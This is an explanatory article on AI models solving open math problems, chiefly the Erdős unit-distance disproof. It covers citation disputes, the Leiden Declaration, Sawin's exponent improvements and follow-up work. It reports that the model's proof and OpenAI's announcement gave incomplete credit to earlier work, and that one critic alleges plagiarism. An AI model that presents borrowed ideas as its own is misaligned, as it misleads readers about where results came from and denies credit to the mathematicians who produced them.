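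Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got a disproof from the public model GPT-5.5 soon after the announcement by adding a small hint. The article does not give the wording, so it is unclear how much the hint helped. It could have revealed almost nothing, like "look for a counterexample", or it could have included the step that Tsimerman did not take, like "let the degree of the field grow". Ma also knew that a disproof existed. The replication suggests that OpenAI's unreleased model was not the only one able to carry out the argument, but not that GPT-5.5 would have found it without help.

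Anthropic also reported that its model Claude Mythos had solved the problem. In The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic employees describe a system in which separate copies of Mythos worked on the problem, one copy summarized their approaches, and further copies continued from the summary. Mythos often used a different approach from OpenAI's model, though it reportedly also found OpenAI's solution. Daniel Litt called Mythos's result "a bit worse".

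A proof on Anthropic's website, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, appears to be the version the company published. It takes its unit steps from units of number fields instead of split primes, and its exponent is 1 + c·(log log log n)/(log log n). The exponent still falls to 1 as n grows, so the proof refutes Erdős's sharper bound but not the weaker conjecture. This suggests that there was more than one way to get more unit distances than the grid gives. But Anthropic's staff, like Ma, chose the problem after learning that the conjecture was false.

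### Are there many more problems like this?

In his comment, Litt asks why a well-known problem with a fairly short solution can stay open for so long. The people working on it may have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or the solution may need ideas from a field that most of them do not know. Both explanations apply to the unit distance problem. Litt finds this uncomfortable, because it suggests that the incentives for mathematicians to specialize "have cost us some high-quality science".

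He thinks such cases have been relatively rare in the past but suspects mathematicians are "about to find out about quite a few more". He does not expect them to be equally common in every field. In his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, so few people work on each problem that nearly all problems could use more attention. But the famous ones usually seem to need new theory rather than a clever argument.

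The early success rates suggest that AI could easily solve only a small share of open problems. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. He thinks this is mostly because it can solve only a small set of them, not because it has a small chance of solving each one. Google DeepMind's agent had solved about 2.5% of the open Erdős problems it tried. Rybin attributes AI's apparent strength in combinatorics mainly to the far greater attention that Erdős's problems receive, so counting successes by field is a poor way to tell where the easy problems are.

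Litt's forecast has held up well. The sum-product conjecture was disproved within days, and by October OpenAI had published results on 372 problems. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was disproved two months after the unit distance conjecture. It concerns maps given by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture is that if this number is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the map must be reversible, so no two points can go to the same place.

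In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found by AI on 19 July. The counterexample is a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place. Anyone who knows the formulas can check this by calculation.

Bloom's account fits the Jacobian counterexample less well than it fits the unit distance proof. Specialists who read the unit distance proof could soon explain it as a natural generalization of Erdős's grid. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, said that one could check the example but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Two days after the announcement, mathematicians knew that the example worked but not why it existed. Patient search may explain the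 discovery, but it is harder to name the known tools that mathematicians had failed to combine.

In December, Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The question also fits Litt's description of a well-known problem with a short solution.

### Gowers's bet

Gowers made a stronger forecast in May. He bet that progress in AI mathematics would not soon plateau, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to "explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". He has clearly won the first part. To win the second, he needs results that neither neglect of the problem nor a lucky search for a counterexample can explain. The best test so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that many mathematicians considered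 the most important open problem in mathematics.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof on 20 November, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several Lean proof checkers. The result was a proof rather than a counterexample, and the problem had already received plenty of attention. It also went well beyond what Kevin Buzzard had thought possible in July, when he told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof.

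The unit distance proof came from a single prompt, so it is stronger evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof is. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the Riemann work as a collaboration in which Alpöge steered the search, starting in an easier setting, and Claude supplied an essential idea near the end.

It is also too early to tell whether the proof combines known tools or contains a major new idea. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians could explain the unit distance proof in hindsight within days because it was only a few pages long.

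## Did the proof credit the earlier work it relied on?

The model's proof applied known tools to a new problem, so part of the credit belongs to the people who made those tools. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The model's response names several famous theorems but cites no papers. OpenAI's published paper credits the source of its number fields but not the earlier work closest to its pigeonhole step, while the companion paper by Alon and colleagues credits both.

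### Where the ideas came from

Mathematicians did not know whether a class field tower could be infinite until Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that some are. Their result let the model find infinitely many fields with the same root discriminant.

The proof also required chosen primes to split in all these fields. In 2001 Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire described a general method for building towers in which primes in a set S may ramify and primes in a set T must split completely. The model's tower is the case where S is empty and T contains the prime ideals above q₁, …, q_t. In 2021 Hajir, Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna extended the method and built towers with infinitely many split primes.

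The pigeonhole step comes from a different part of number theory. Alon and colleagues trace it to an idea of Philippe Michel, Kannan Soundararajan, Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, which Ellenberg and Venkatesh recorded in a 2007 paper. That paper bounds the number of ideal classes whose ℓ-th power is trivial, known as the ℓ-torsion of the class group. An ideal has trivial class when a single number generates it.

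The method starts with several small split prime ideals. If two of them, P₁ and P₂, differ by an ℓ-torsion class, then P₁^ℓ and P₂^ℓ lie in the same class, so a single number generates their quotient. Because the primes are small, this number has a small denominator and small absolute values. But if the primes are small enough compared with the field's discriminant, no such number exists. No two of the primes can then differ by an ℓ-torsion class, so if there are many of them, only a small share of the classes can be ℓ-torsion.

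In the field Q(√−23), an example for ℓ = 2, the prime 2 splits into a prime ideal P and its conjugate. If a number (a+b√−23)/2 generated P², then a² + 23b² would equal 16. The only whole-number solutions are b = 0 and a = ±4, which give the numbers 2 and −2. But these generate the product of P and its conjugate, not P². The class of P is therefore not 2-torsion, so at most half of the classes are 2-torsion.

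Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one number from this argument, and its exact size mattered, while the model's proof needed exponentially many numbers and allowed an enormous denominator. Alon and colleagues call the two strategies similar but say many of the details are "rather different".

Mathematicians had also used infinite class field towers to arrange points in spaces of high dimension. Hendrik Lenstra built error-correcting codes from them in 1986, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman built sphere packings in 1987. Such packings rely on the same fact as the model's packing bound: the absolute values of a nonzero integer of K in the f chosen embeddings have a product of at least 1. The sum of their squares is then at least f, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Points of the lattice are therefore at least √f apart, and balls of radius √f/2 around them do not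 overlap. A lattice cell has volume (r/2)^f, where r is the root discriminant of K, so for large f the balls fill a fraction of roughly

(πe/2r)^f

of the space. If r stays bounded along the tower, this fraction shrinks only exponentially as the dimension grows, as it also does for the densest packings known.

In coding and sphere packing, the dimension is meant to grow, so it is natural to use a sequence of ever larger fields. The unit distance problem stays in the plane, where the integers of a large field do not form a lattice. Alon and colleagues therefore consider letting the field's degree grow a new ingredient of the model's argument. They note that others had already counted numbers of absolute value 1, but in a fixed CM field.

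### What each text cites

In the table, "name only" means that a text names the mathematicians without citing their papers.

| Earlier work | Model's response | OpenAI's paper | OpenAI's announcement | Companion paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golod and Shafarevich, 1964 | Name only | Yes | Name only | Yes, and in the abstract |
| Hajir and Maire, 2001 | No | Yes | No | Only in Wang's comment |
| Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2021 | No | Yes | No | Yes, and in the abstract |
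| Ellenberg and Venkatesh, 2007 | No | No | No | Yes, and in the abstract |
| Lenstra; Litsyn and Tsfasman | No | No | No | Yes |

The model's response introduces "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument with prescribed splitting" at the start, so it does not present the towers as the model's own idea. The pigeonhole step has no such label, so a reader can't tell whether it is standard or new.

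OpenAI added references when people edited the proof for publication. The introduction calls the field construction "the Hajir–Maire class-field-tower method", and Remark 3.1 describes it as a special case of Hajir and Maire's 2001 work. The remark also credits Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna with developing the step that forces primes to split. The 2001 paper is therefore more prominent in OpenAI's proof than in the companion paper. But none of the 30 entries in OpenAI's reference list is by Ellenberg or Venkatesh.

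The announcement gives much less credit to earlier work. OpenAI names many mathematicians who had worked on unit distances, including Székely, Pach and Solymosi. It names only two of the people whose number theory made the construction possible, Golod and Shafarevich, and only in the phrase "Golod–Shafarevich theory". It acknowledges that the tools were already known but doesn't mention that mathematicians were still developing them in 2021.

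### Wood's argument about credit

In her comment in the companion paper, Wood objects that the AI's paper does not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. She may have been judging a draft with fewer references than the published version. Her objection still applies to the published paper's pigeonhole step, but much less to its towers.

When a human author leaves out a closely related paper, she writes, mathematicians assume that the author didn't know about it and found the idea independently, because professional norms require authors to cite work that influenced them. She says a language model can't get the same benefit of the doubt because it is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work".

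Wood put this more strongly, telling Scientific American that if a human had known the earlier results and not credited them, "that would be professional malpractice". She did not accuse anyone at OpenAI of malpractice.

The argument is weak where it relies on the word "familiar", because a model may have trained on a paper without that paper influencing a particular step. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. In the closing pages of the rewritten chain of thought that OpenAI released, the model works out how to force primes to split. It doesn't name Hajir, Maire or Ramakrishna, but it does mention inequalities of Tsfasman and Vlăduţ, which limit how many small primes can split in an infinite tower. This suggests that the model drew on research about such towers, but not which papers. Because the text is a rewritten summary, the missing names are only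 weak evidence about whether the model used those mathematicians' work.

The pigeonhole step could also plausibly have been rediscovered independently, because the principle is elementary and dividing two ideals of the same class is a natural next move. The companion paper attributes the ideas to earlier authors only "at least in retrospect". The theorems about towers are in textbooks such as Helmut Koch's *Galois Theory of p-Extensions*, which both papers cite. Using them without citing the original articles would not normally draw objections.

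So the published paper's omission looks minor, and Wood's phrase about malpractice would be too harsh for it. Her argument is more convincing as a reason to change the rule. When a human omits a source, colleagues can ask them where the idea came from. Nobody can get a reliable answer to that question from a model, so the people who publish its work have to search the literature themselves.

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, gives another reason to cite sources. He compares citations to lighthouses that mark where understanding advanced, and denies that their purpose is to reward people. The unit distance proof illustrates this. The nine mathematicians learned from Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work on infinitely many split primes that the model did not need to balance primes so carefully against class numbers. Someone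 who had only the model's response would have had to find that work without a reference. A proof checker such as Lean would not help them find it, because it can confirm a step without any record of who thought of it first.

### The same complaint in August

The dispute sharpened after OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University argues that OpenAI effectively plagiarized his research in a paper that improves the best estimate of how densely spheres can fill spaces of very high dimension. According to the magazine, the proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, but OpenAI presents the argument as its own.

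Another of the ten results shows that some groups are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain sense. The proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. He blamed the company's publicity instead. In its press release, OpenAI had claimed that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", wording that it later corrected.

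OpenAI responded that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and planned small updates to the paper. Fournier-Facio's criticism also applies to the unit distance result, where the paper gave far more credit to earlier work than the announcement did. Miller's charge is more serious than anything Wood wrote in May, because it concerns an argument that a whole proof depends on.

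### Wang's question about consent

In the companion paper, Victor Wang asks whether mathematicians agreed to this use of their work, a question that even a complete list of references would not have answered. He says the "implicit social contract between mathematicians and AI companies" deserves more attention. He asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, when they wrote what he calls their "beautiful papers", expected an AI to use them for headline results that might make a company money. He also asks whether mathematicians who post papers on arXiv, the free online archive, want AI to have them for free as well.

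Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, a newsletter post from the week of the announcement, says this passage came closest to what the occasion called for. It criticizes the nine for otherwise saying almost nothing about the politics of AI, and points out that OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public. A famous theorem is useful publicity for such a company, even though the theorem has no obvious commercial use.

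Wang's worry is open to objection, because nobody owns a theorem and companies have long used published mathematics, for instance in cryptography, without asking the people who proved it. Mathematicians also post their papers so that strangers will build on them. But an author who is happy for any reader to use a theorem may still object to a company copying the whole literature to train a product. Collas adds that, according to practitioners, AI companies found the published literature insufficient for training and commissioned new material from mathematicians. Unlike the people who wrote the existing papers, those mathematicians could agree to terms.

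Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna do not appear to have commented publicly on the proof. Wang did not claim to know what they wanted, and they may be pleased that their method settled a famous problem.

### What rules have mathematicians proposed?

The most widely supported proposal is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June, thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement. A working group of 16 people had spent eight months drafting it after a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, so it was not a reaction to the unit distance proof. One member of the group, Rodrigo Ochigame, later criticized OpenAI's secrecy about the result. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

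The Declaration makes human authors solely responsible for complete and accurate citations, whatever tools they used. Because AI is known to attribute ideas poorly, authors must make a "proactive effort" to find the sources that made a result possible. If they cannot attribute an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper.

This avoids the problem in Wood's argument, since nobody has to establish what a model knew. By this standard, OpenAI did well on the towers and badly on the pigeonhole step, for which it neither cited a source nor said that it could not find one. The Declaration does not specify how long authors must search. It took specialists to connect the pigeonhole step with a paper about class groups, and authors without such colleagues could easily miss the connection.

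OpenAI's paper also lists no human author, so no named person takes responsibility for its references. Collas makes a similar complaint about the August results. For those, OpenAI cited the Leiden Declaration and declined to claim human authorship, but named nobody other mathematicians could question. Collas therefore wants every company that announces a theorem to name someone who can answer questions about it, and to set terms for attributing and building on the result.

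The Declaration also addresses Wang's question. It asks professional societies to insist that nobody use mathematical material as training data without consent, and that publishing agreements let authors opt out. These recommendations have no means of enforcement, and an opt-out in future agreements would not affect papers that companies have already used for training.

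## Has the proof taught mathematicians anything new?

The number theory in the proof was already published, so the proof could mainly teach mathematicians new uses for it. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof taught us something new, because it showed that constructions from number theory are much more useful for such problems than people had suspected, and that the number theory involved can be very deep. But the proof introduced no powerful geometric tools or unexpected facts about the structure of point sets, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

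Bloom also predicted that many algebraic number theorists would look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry in the coming months.

### Sawin's exponent of 1.014

The model's proof gave no value for the gain in the exponent, and the example by the nine gave only about 6 × 10^(−38). In a paper written at the time of the announcement, Sawin proved that for arbitrarily large n, some set of n points has at least a constant times n^1.014114 unit-distance pairs. He kept the model's strategy, sharpened every step, and then chose values for four parameters:

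- T is the set of odd primes that ramify in the base field. Sawin takes the 13 primes from 3 to 43.
- S is the set of primes that supply the unit steps. He takes 22 primes between 2 and 179.
- k(p) is the power he allows for the prime ideals above each p in S. It falls from 50 for p = 2 to 6 for the largest primes.
- R is the radius of the window, which he sets at 72.

The gain in the exponent is a quotient. Its numerator measures how many partners each point has, and its denominator measures how many points the set needs. Working out Sawin's formula term by term gives these values:

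| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Choices among prime ideals | 9.67 |
| Loss to the class number and units | −5.78 |
| Loss at the edge of the window | −0.01 |
| **Numerator** | **3.88** |
| Fineness of the lattice, set by the primes and their powers | 270.09 |
| Size of the window | 4.97 |
| **Denominator** | **275.06** |

The quotient is 0.0141. Nearly all of the denominator comes from the primes, so small primes help. The nine needed a prime that splits completely, and the smallest available was 101. Sawin also accepts primes that split only partly. If L has degree f, each of the ten smallest primes in S factors into at least f/4 different prime ideals, and each of the other twelve into f/2. A completely split prime gives f, but 2, 3 and 5 make the lattice so much coarser than 101 does that using them is still better.

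Partial splitting also makes it easier to keep the tower infinite. A prime splits completely when its Frobenius element is the identity, but Sawin in effect requires only that the square of this element be the identity. In the field generated by the square roots of the primes in T, every symmetry has order 1 or 2, so its square is already the identity. Small primes therefore no longer have to meet all the conditions that 101 met. With 13 primes in T, the Golod–Shafarevich theorem leaves room for exactly the 22 primes in S.

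Sawin also reduced how much is lost to the class number. He builds his tower from unramified extensions of the quadratic field Q(√(3·5·7⋯43)), so the root discriminant of L is about 1.6 × 10^8. In a tower over the rationals like the one the nine used, the root discriminant could approach 6.5 × 10^15 with the same 13 primes. He also counts with the relative class number, the class number of K divided by that of L.

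The theorem is stated only for arbitrarily large n, but it can be extended to show that Erdős's bound fails for all large n. Sawin shows that the degree f can be any sufficiently large power of 2, and copies of one set placed far apart can fill the gaps between the resulting sizes. At worst, this halves the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, leaving an exponent of about 1.007.

### Later records

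Sawin wrote that he had not optimized his parameters very carefully, and others found a better exponent within a day. The page *Erdős unit distance exponent*, in Terence Tao's list of optimization constants, records who improved the exponent and how.

| Exponent | Date in May | Found by | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01411 | 20 | Sawin | |
| 1.03184 | 21 | mlewko | 74 primes in T and 1,082 in S |
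| 1.03190 | 22 | spiderduckpig | A few different primes in T |
| 1.03335 | 22 | spiderduckpig | A finer test for infinite towers |
| 1.03447 | 22 | Naslund | The finer test and three changes to Sawin's lemmas |
| 1.03467 | about 24 | Naslund | A corrected optimization |
| 1.03583 | about 25 | Naslund | A better bound on the number of points |

Two contributors posted under pseudonyms on the forum of Bloom's website and on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced mlewko's parameters, which account for about 80% of the total improvement over Sawin's result. The list describes Naslund's results as joint work by a human and the same model.

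The 12 June copy of the list marks every entry after Sawin's as "Unverified". In early July, Tao nevertheless gave 0.03583 on his blog, What's new, as the known lower bound for the gain. No larger value appears to have replaced it since, and there does not seem to be a formal proof of this bound.

Some of these exponents are much easier to check than others. If a contributor changed only the parameters, a reader can put the new numbers into Sawin's formula and confirm that his conditions hold. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) turned the choice of parameters into an integer optimization problem, and its program reproduced Sawin's exponent before searching for better ones. A contributor named Tseng published machine-checkable data for the exponent 1.03158935, which is below the record but comes with an explicit bound for every sufficiently large n. Naslund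 changed the lemmas, so someone has to read the new arguments to check the result.

### How far can the method go?

Sawin calculated that even under ideal conditions, his method could not give an exponent above 1 + 1/4.116, or about 1.243. In that ideal case, every ordinary prime splits completely and the relative class number is 1, the lowest value he could assume.

At the ceiling, using a prime p once is worthwhile only if the gain, 4.116 × log 2 (about 2.853), is greater than the loss, log p. This is true for 17, whose logarithm is 2.833, but not for 19, whose logarithm is 2.944. The ideal construction would therefore use only the primes up to 17, with a power of 5 for the prime 2, 3 for the prime 3, 2 for the prime 5, and 1 for the rest. Real towers cannot make all these small primes split completely while keeping the class number at 1, and a proof that the class number must be larger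 would lower the ceiling.

The ceiling of 1.243 does not cover every possible improvement, because Sawin left out changes to the two lemmas used to build the point set and find the unit steps. Naslund changed those lemmas, so the ceiling does not strictly apply to the current record.

Since 1.243 is less than 4/3, Sawin's form of the method could not show that the upper bound n^(4/3) is tight, and that bound has not changed. According to Lean's *Spencer-Szemerédi-Trotter unit-distance upper bound*, a problem page for people who write formal proofs, the true value is widely conjectured to be much closer to the upper bound, but the page doesn't name anyone who has conjectured this.

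The disproof prompted Senger (2026) to release *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, notes from an attempt made mostly between 2015 and 2021. Senger supposes that some set has about n^(4/3) unit distances and looks for a contradiction. Under that assumption, the unit circles around the points in Székely's proof form about n^(4/3) arcs and cross about n² times. Senger shows that nearly every arc must have about n^(2/3) crossings, which forces many points into narrow crescents between pairs of circles. Senger hoped this crowding would produce pairs of points closer together than the set allows, but got stuck. The attempt uses nothing from the model's proof, which supports Bloom's view that the construction gives geometers little help with upper bounds.

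### Sums and products

Bloom and colleagues disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers by proving that, for some constant c > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets A for which the set of sums A+A and the set of products AA each have at most |A|^(2−c) elements, where |A| is the size of A. They sketch a calculation that gives c ≥ 0.00000087, but warn readers not to take the number too seriously.

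They start from a known example in which A contains all products of a number from a geometric progression G, such as 1, 2, 4, …, 2^m, and a number from an interval P. AA has relatively few elements because multiplying pairs of elements of G gives only about twice as many numbers as G contains. But the elements of G grow exponentially, so the sums spread out and A+A has close to |A|² elements.

In a totally real field of large degree f, units can replace the powers of 2. On the order of Y^(f−1) units, up to a factor of C^f for some constant C, change the size of a number by a factor of at most e^Y in each embedding. The interval P becomes a box of integers of the field, with side length proportional to X.

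Using units this way reduces the number of products by a factor of about Y^(f−1), while the number of sums is at most about e^(Yf) times |A|, again ignoring constants to the power f. X and Y stay fixed as f grows, so |A| is exponential in f, and both factors are fixed powers of |A|. A large enough Y makes the reduction in products outweigh the constants, and a large enough X then keeps the number of sums below |A|^(1+ε) for any chosen ε > 0.

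The lemma that GPT-5.5 Pro suggested ensures that the products of units and box elements are also distinct. If the absolute value of a unit u is between 0.618 and 1.618 in every embedding, then (u − 1/u)² is at least 0 and less than 1 in every embedding. Since (u − 1/u)² is an integer of the field, the product of its values over all embeddings is a whole number and must be 0. Hence u is 1 or −1.

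This construction doesn't require any chosen primes to split. It needs only totally real fields with bounded root discriminant, which Jacques Martinet had already constructed. Lemley and Chew (2026) later proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that the degree of the fields has to grow, because sets built the same way inside any fixed number field obey the conjecture. Whenever the product set of such a set A is smaller than |A|² by a factor of a fixed power of |A|, the sumset A+A has about |A|²/2 elements, almost the maximum.

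So the original question remains open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most. Bloom and colleagues also found counterexamples in finite fields and in some infinite fields where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. In one of these, both sets have at most |A|^1.906 elements, a much larger saving than for real numbers.

### Two problems that resist the method

In his comment in the paper by Alon and colleagues, Sawin explains why the method meets serious obstacles in two closely related problems.

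One is the distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points in the plane can have between them. Erdős's grid gives on the order of n/√(log n), while Guth and Katz's lower bound is of order n/log n, so no arrangement can improve on the grid by more than a factor of order √(log n).

The grid has few distances because many whole numbers are not sums of two squares. For example, 3 never appears an odd number of times in the prime factorization of a sum of two squares, which rules out a quarter of all whole numbers as squared distances. In a larger field, an inert prime ideal P of L, meaning one that does not factor further in K, similarly reduces the number of possible squared distances by a factor of 1 + 1/N(P), where N(P) is the norm of P. For 3 in Q(i), the factor is 4/3.

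Sawin compares two estimates for a window of radius R. It contains about (πR²)^f/√Δ_K points, and their squared distances are among about (4R²)^f/√Δ_L numbers, where Δ_K and Δ_L are the absolute values of the discriminants. To get fewer distances than points, the product of the factors 1 + 1/N(P) has to exceed about

(4/π)^f · √(Δ_K/Δ_L).

The published comment omits the square root over Δ_K, which does not affect the argument. This threshold grows exponentially with f, much as the class number does in the unit distance problem. But inert primes do far less than split primes to offset this growth. A split prime ideal can multiply the number of choices by k+1, however large its norm, whereas an inert one of norm 101 contributes a factor of only 1.0099.

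The gain is too small even in the best case, where all the primes below x split completely in L and the prime ideals above them are inert in K. The product is then about (log x)^f, apart from a constant to the power f. But using the Golod–Shafarevich theorem to force this requires about √(x/log x) ramified primes, which make the discriminant exponentially large in f·√(x/log x). For x = 1,000,000, the product helps by a factor of about 15 per degree, while the discriminant hurts by a factor of roughly e^269 per degree, ignoring constants in the exponent.

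The other problem is to find the maximum number of unit distances among n points in three-dimensional space. A ball of radius n^(1/3) in the cubic grid contains about n points. The roughly n² pairs of these points have only about n^(2/3) possible squared distances, so at least one distance occurs about n^(4/3) times. A careful choice of distance raises this to n^(4/3) log log n.

To do better with number fields, Sawin replaces the sum of three squares with another quadratic form in three variables over L. This beats n^(4/3) only if the value at 1 of a certain L-function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function, exceeds about

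N(D)^(1/3) · √Δ_L,

where N(D) is the norm of the form's discriminant. Sawin leaves out factors that depend only on f. The value is a product over prime ideals, with a factor of 1/(1 − 1/N(P)) for each split one and 1/(1 + 1/N(P)) for each inert one. As before, primes of large norm contribute almost nothing, and this time the inert ones make the product smaller. Neither calculation rules out a construction of a different kind.

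### Did number theorists move into discrete geometry?

The mathematician Cosmin Pohoata named the two ways of enlarging Erdős's grid, according to *What's new*. Adding more primes in a fixed field is "horizontal amplification", and raising the field's degree, as the model did, is "vertical amplification". Pohoata used vertical amplification in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026). The problem is to find how few values a polynomial in two variables can take on pairs of numbers from a finite set, if the polynomial is not a disguised sum or product.

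Others returned to repeated distances. If A is part of a square grid of n points, its squared distances are whole numbers up to 2n, so at least one of them must occur on the order of |A|²/n times. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) strengthens this bound and uses grids from number fields of high degree as a "robust counterexample" to the unit distance conjecture. Its proof avoids the class group, whereas the model's proof required finding many ideals in the same class.

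*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (Pohoata, July 2026) gives the most complete geometric answer. The problem is to place n points in a unit square, and draw a line through each, so that the smallest distance from any point to another point's line is as large as possible. An earlier paper by Pohoata and two colleagues had shown that this distance is at most n^(−2/3+o(1)), but the best construction achieved only about n^(−0.811). The new construction achieves n^(−2/3−ε) for every ε > 0, which settles the exponent.

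The construction needs a large set of numbers in which no two differ by a perfect square. In a totally real field, Pohoata takes integers whose trace, the sum of their values in all embeddings, is 0. The difference of any two of them also has trace 0, so it can't be a nonzero square, whose trace is a sum of squares of real numbers and therefore positive. In Q(√2), for example, (1+√2)² = 3+2√2 has trace 6. Requiring the trace to be 0 removes one of the field's f dimensions, and this loss matters less as f grows. Pohoata points out that this use of number fields is very different from the model's, since one fixed field of high degree is enough for each ε, without a tower.

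The answer also affects the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks how large the smallest triangle among n points in a unit square can be. The best upper bound for that problem comes from the bound n^(−2/3+o(1)). Since that exponent is now known to be correct, a better bound for triangles will have to come from another argument.

Judging by the range of problems, Bloom's prediction came true quickly, but he was less accurate about who would do the work. Number theory seems to have entered discrete geometry largely because people already working on problems in discrete geometry learned it. Sawin is a number theorist, but Pohoata had been working on the minimal distance problem before the disproof, and Bloom had to learn the class field theory. *Discrepancy of geometric incidences* (2026), which also relies on Martinet's fields, defines a number field from scratch and refers readers to a textbook,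 as one would for combinatorialists.

*On ill-distributed B₃ and B₄ sets* (2026) studies sets of numbers in which all sums of three or four elements are different, and cites OpenAI's paper and the companion paper. Its final proof came out of repeated exchanges with ChatGPT-6 Astra.
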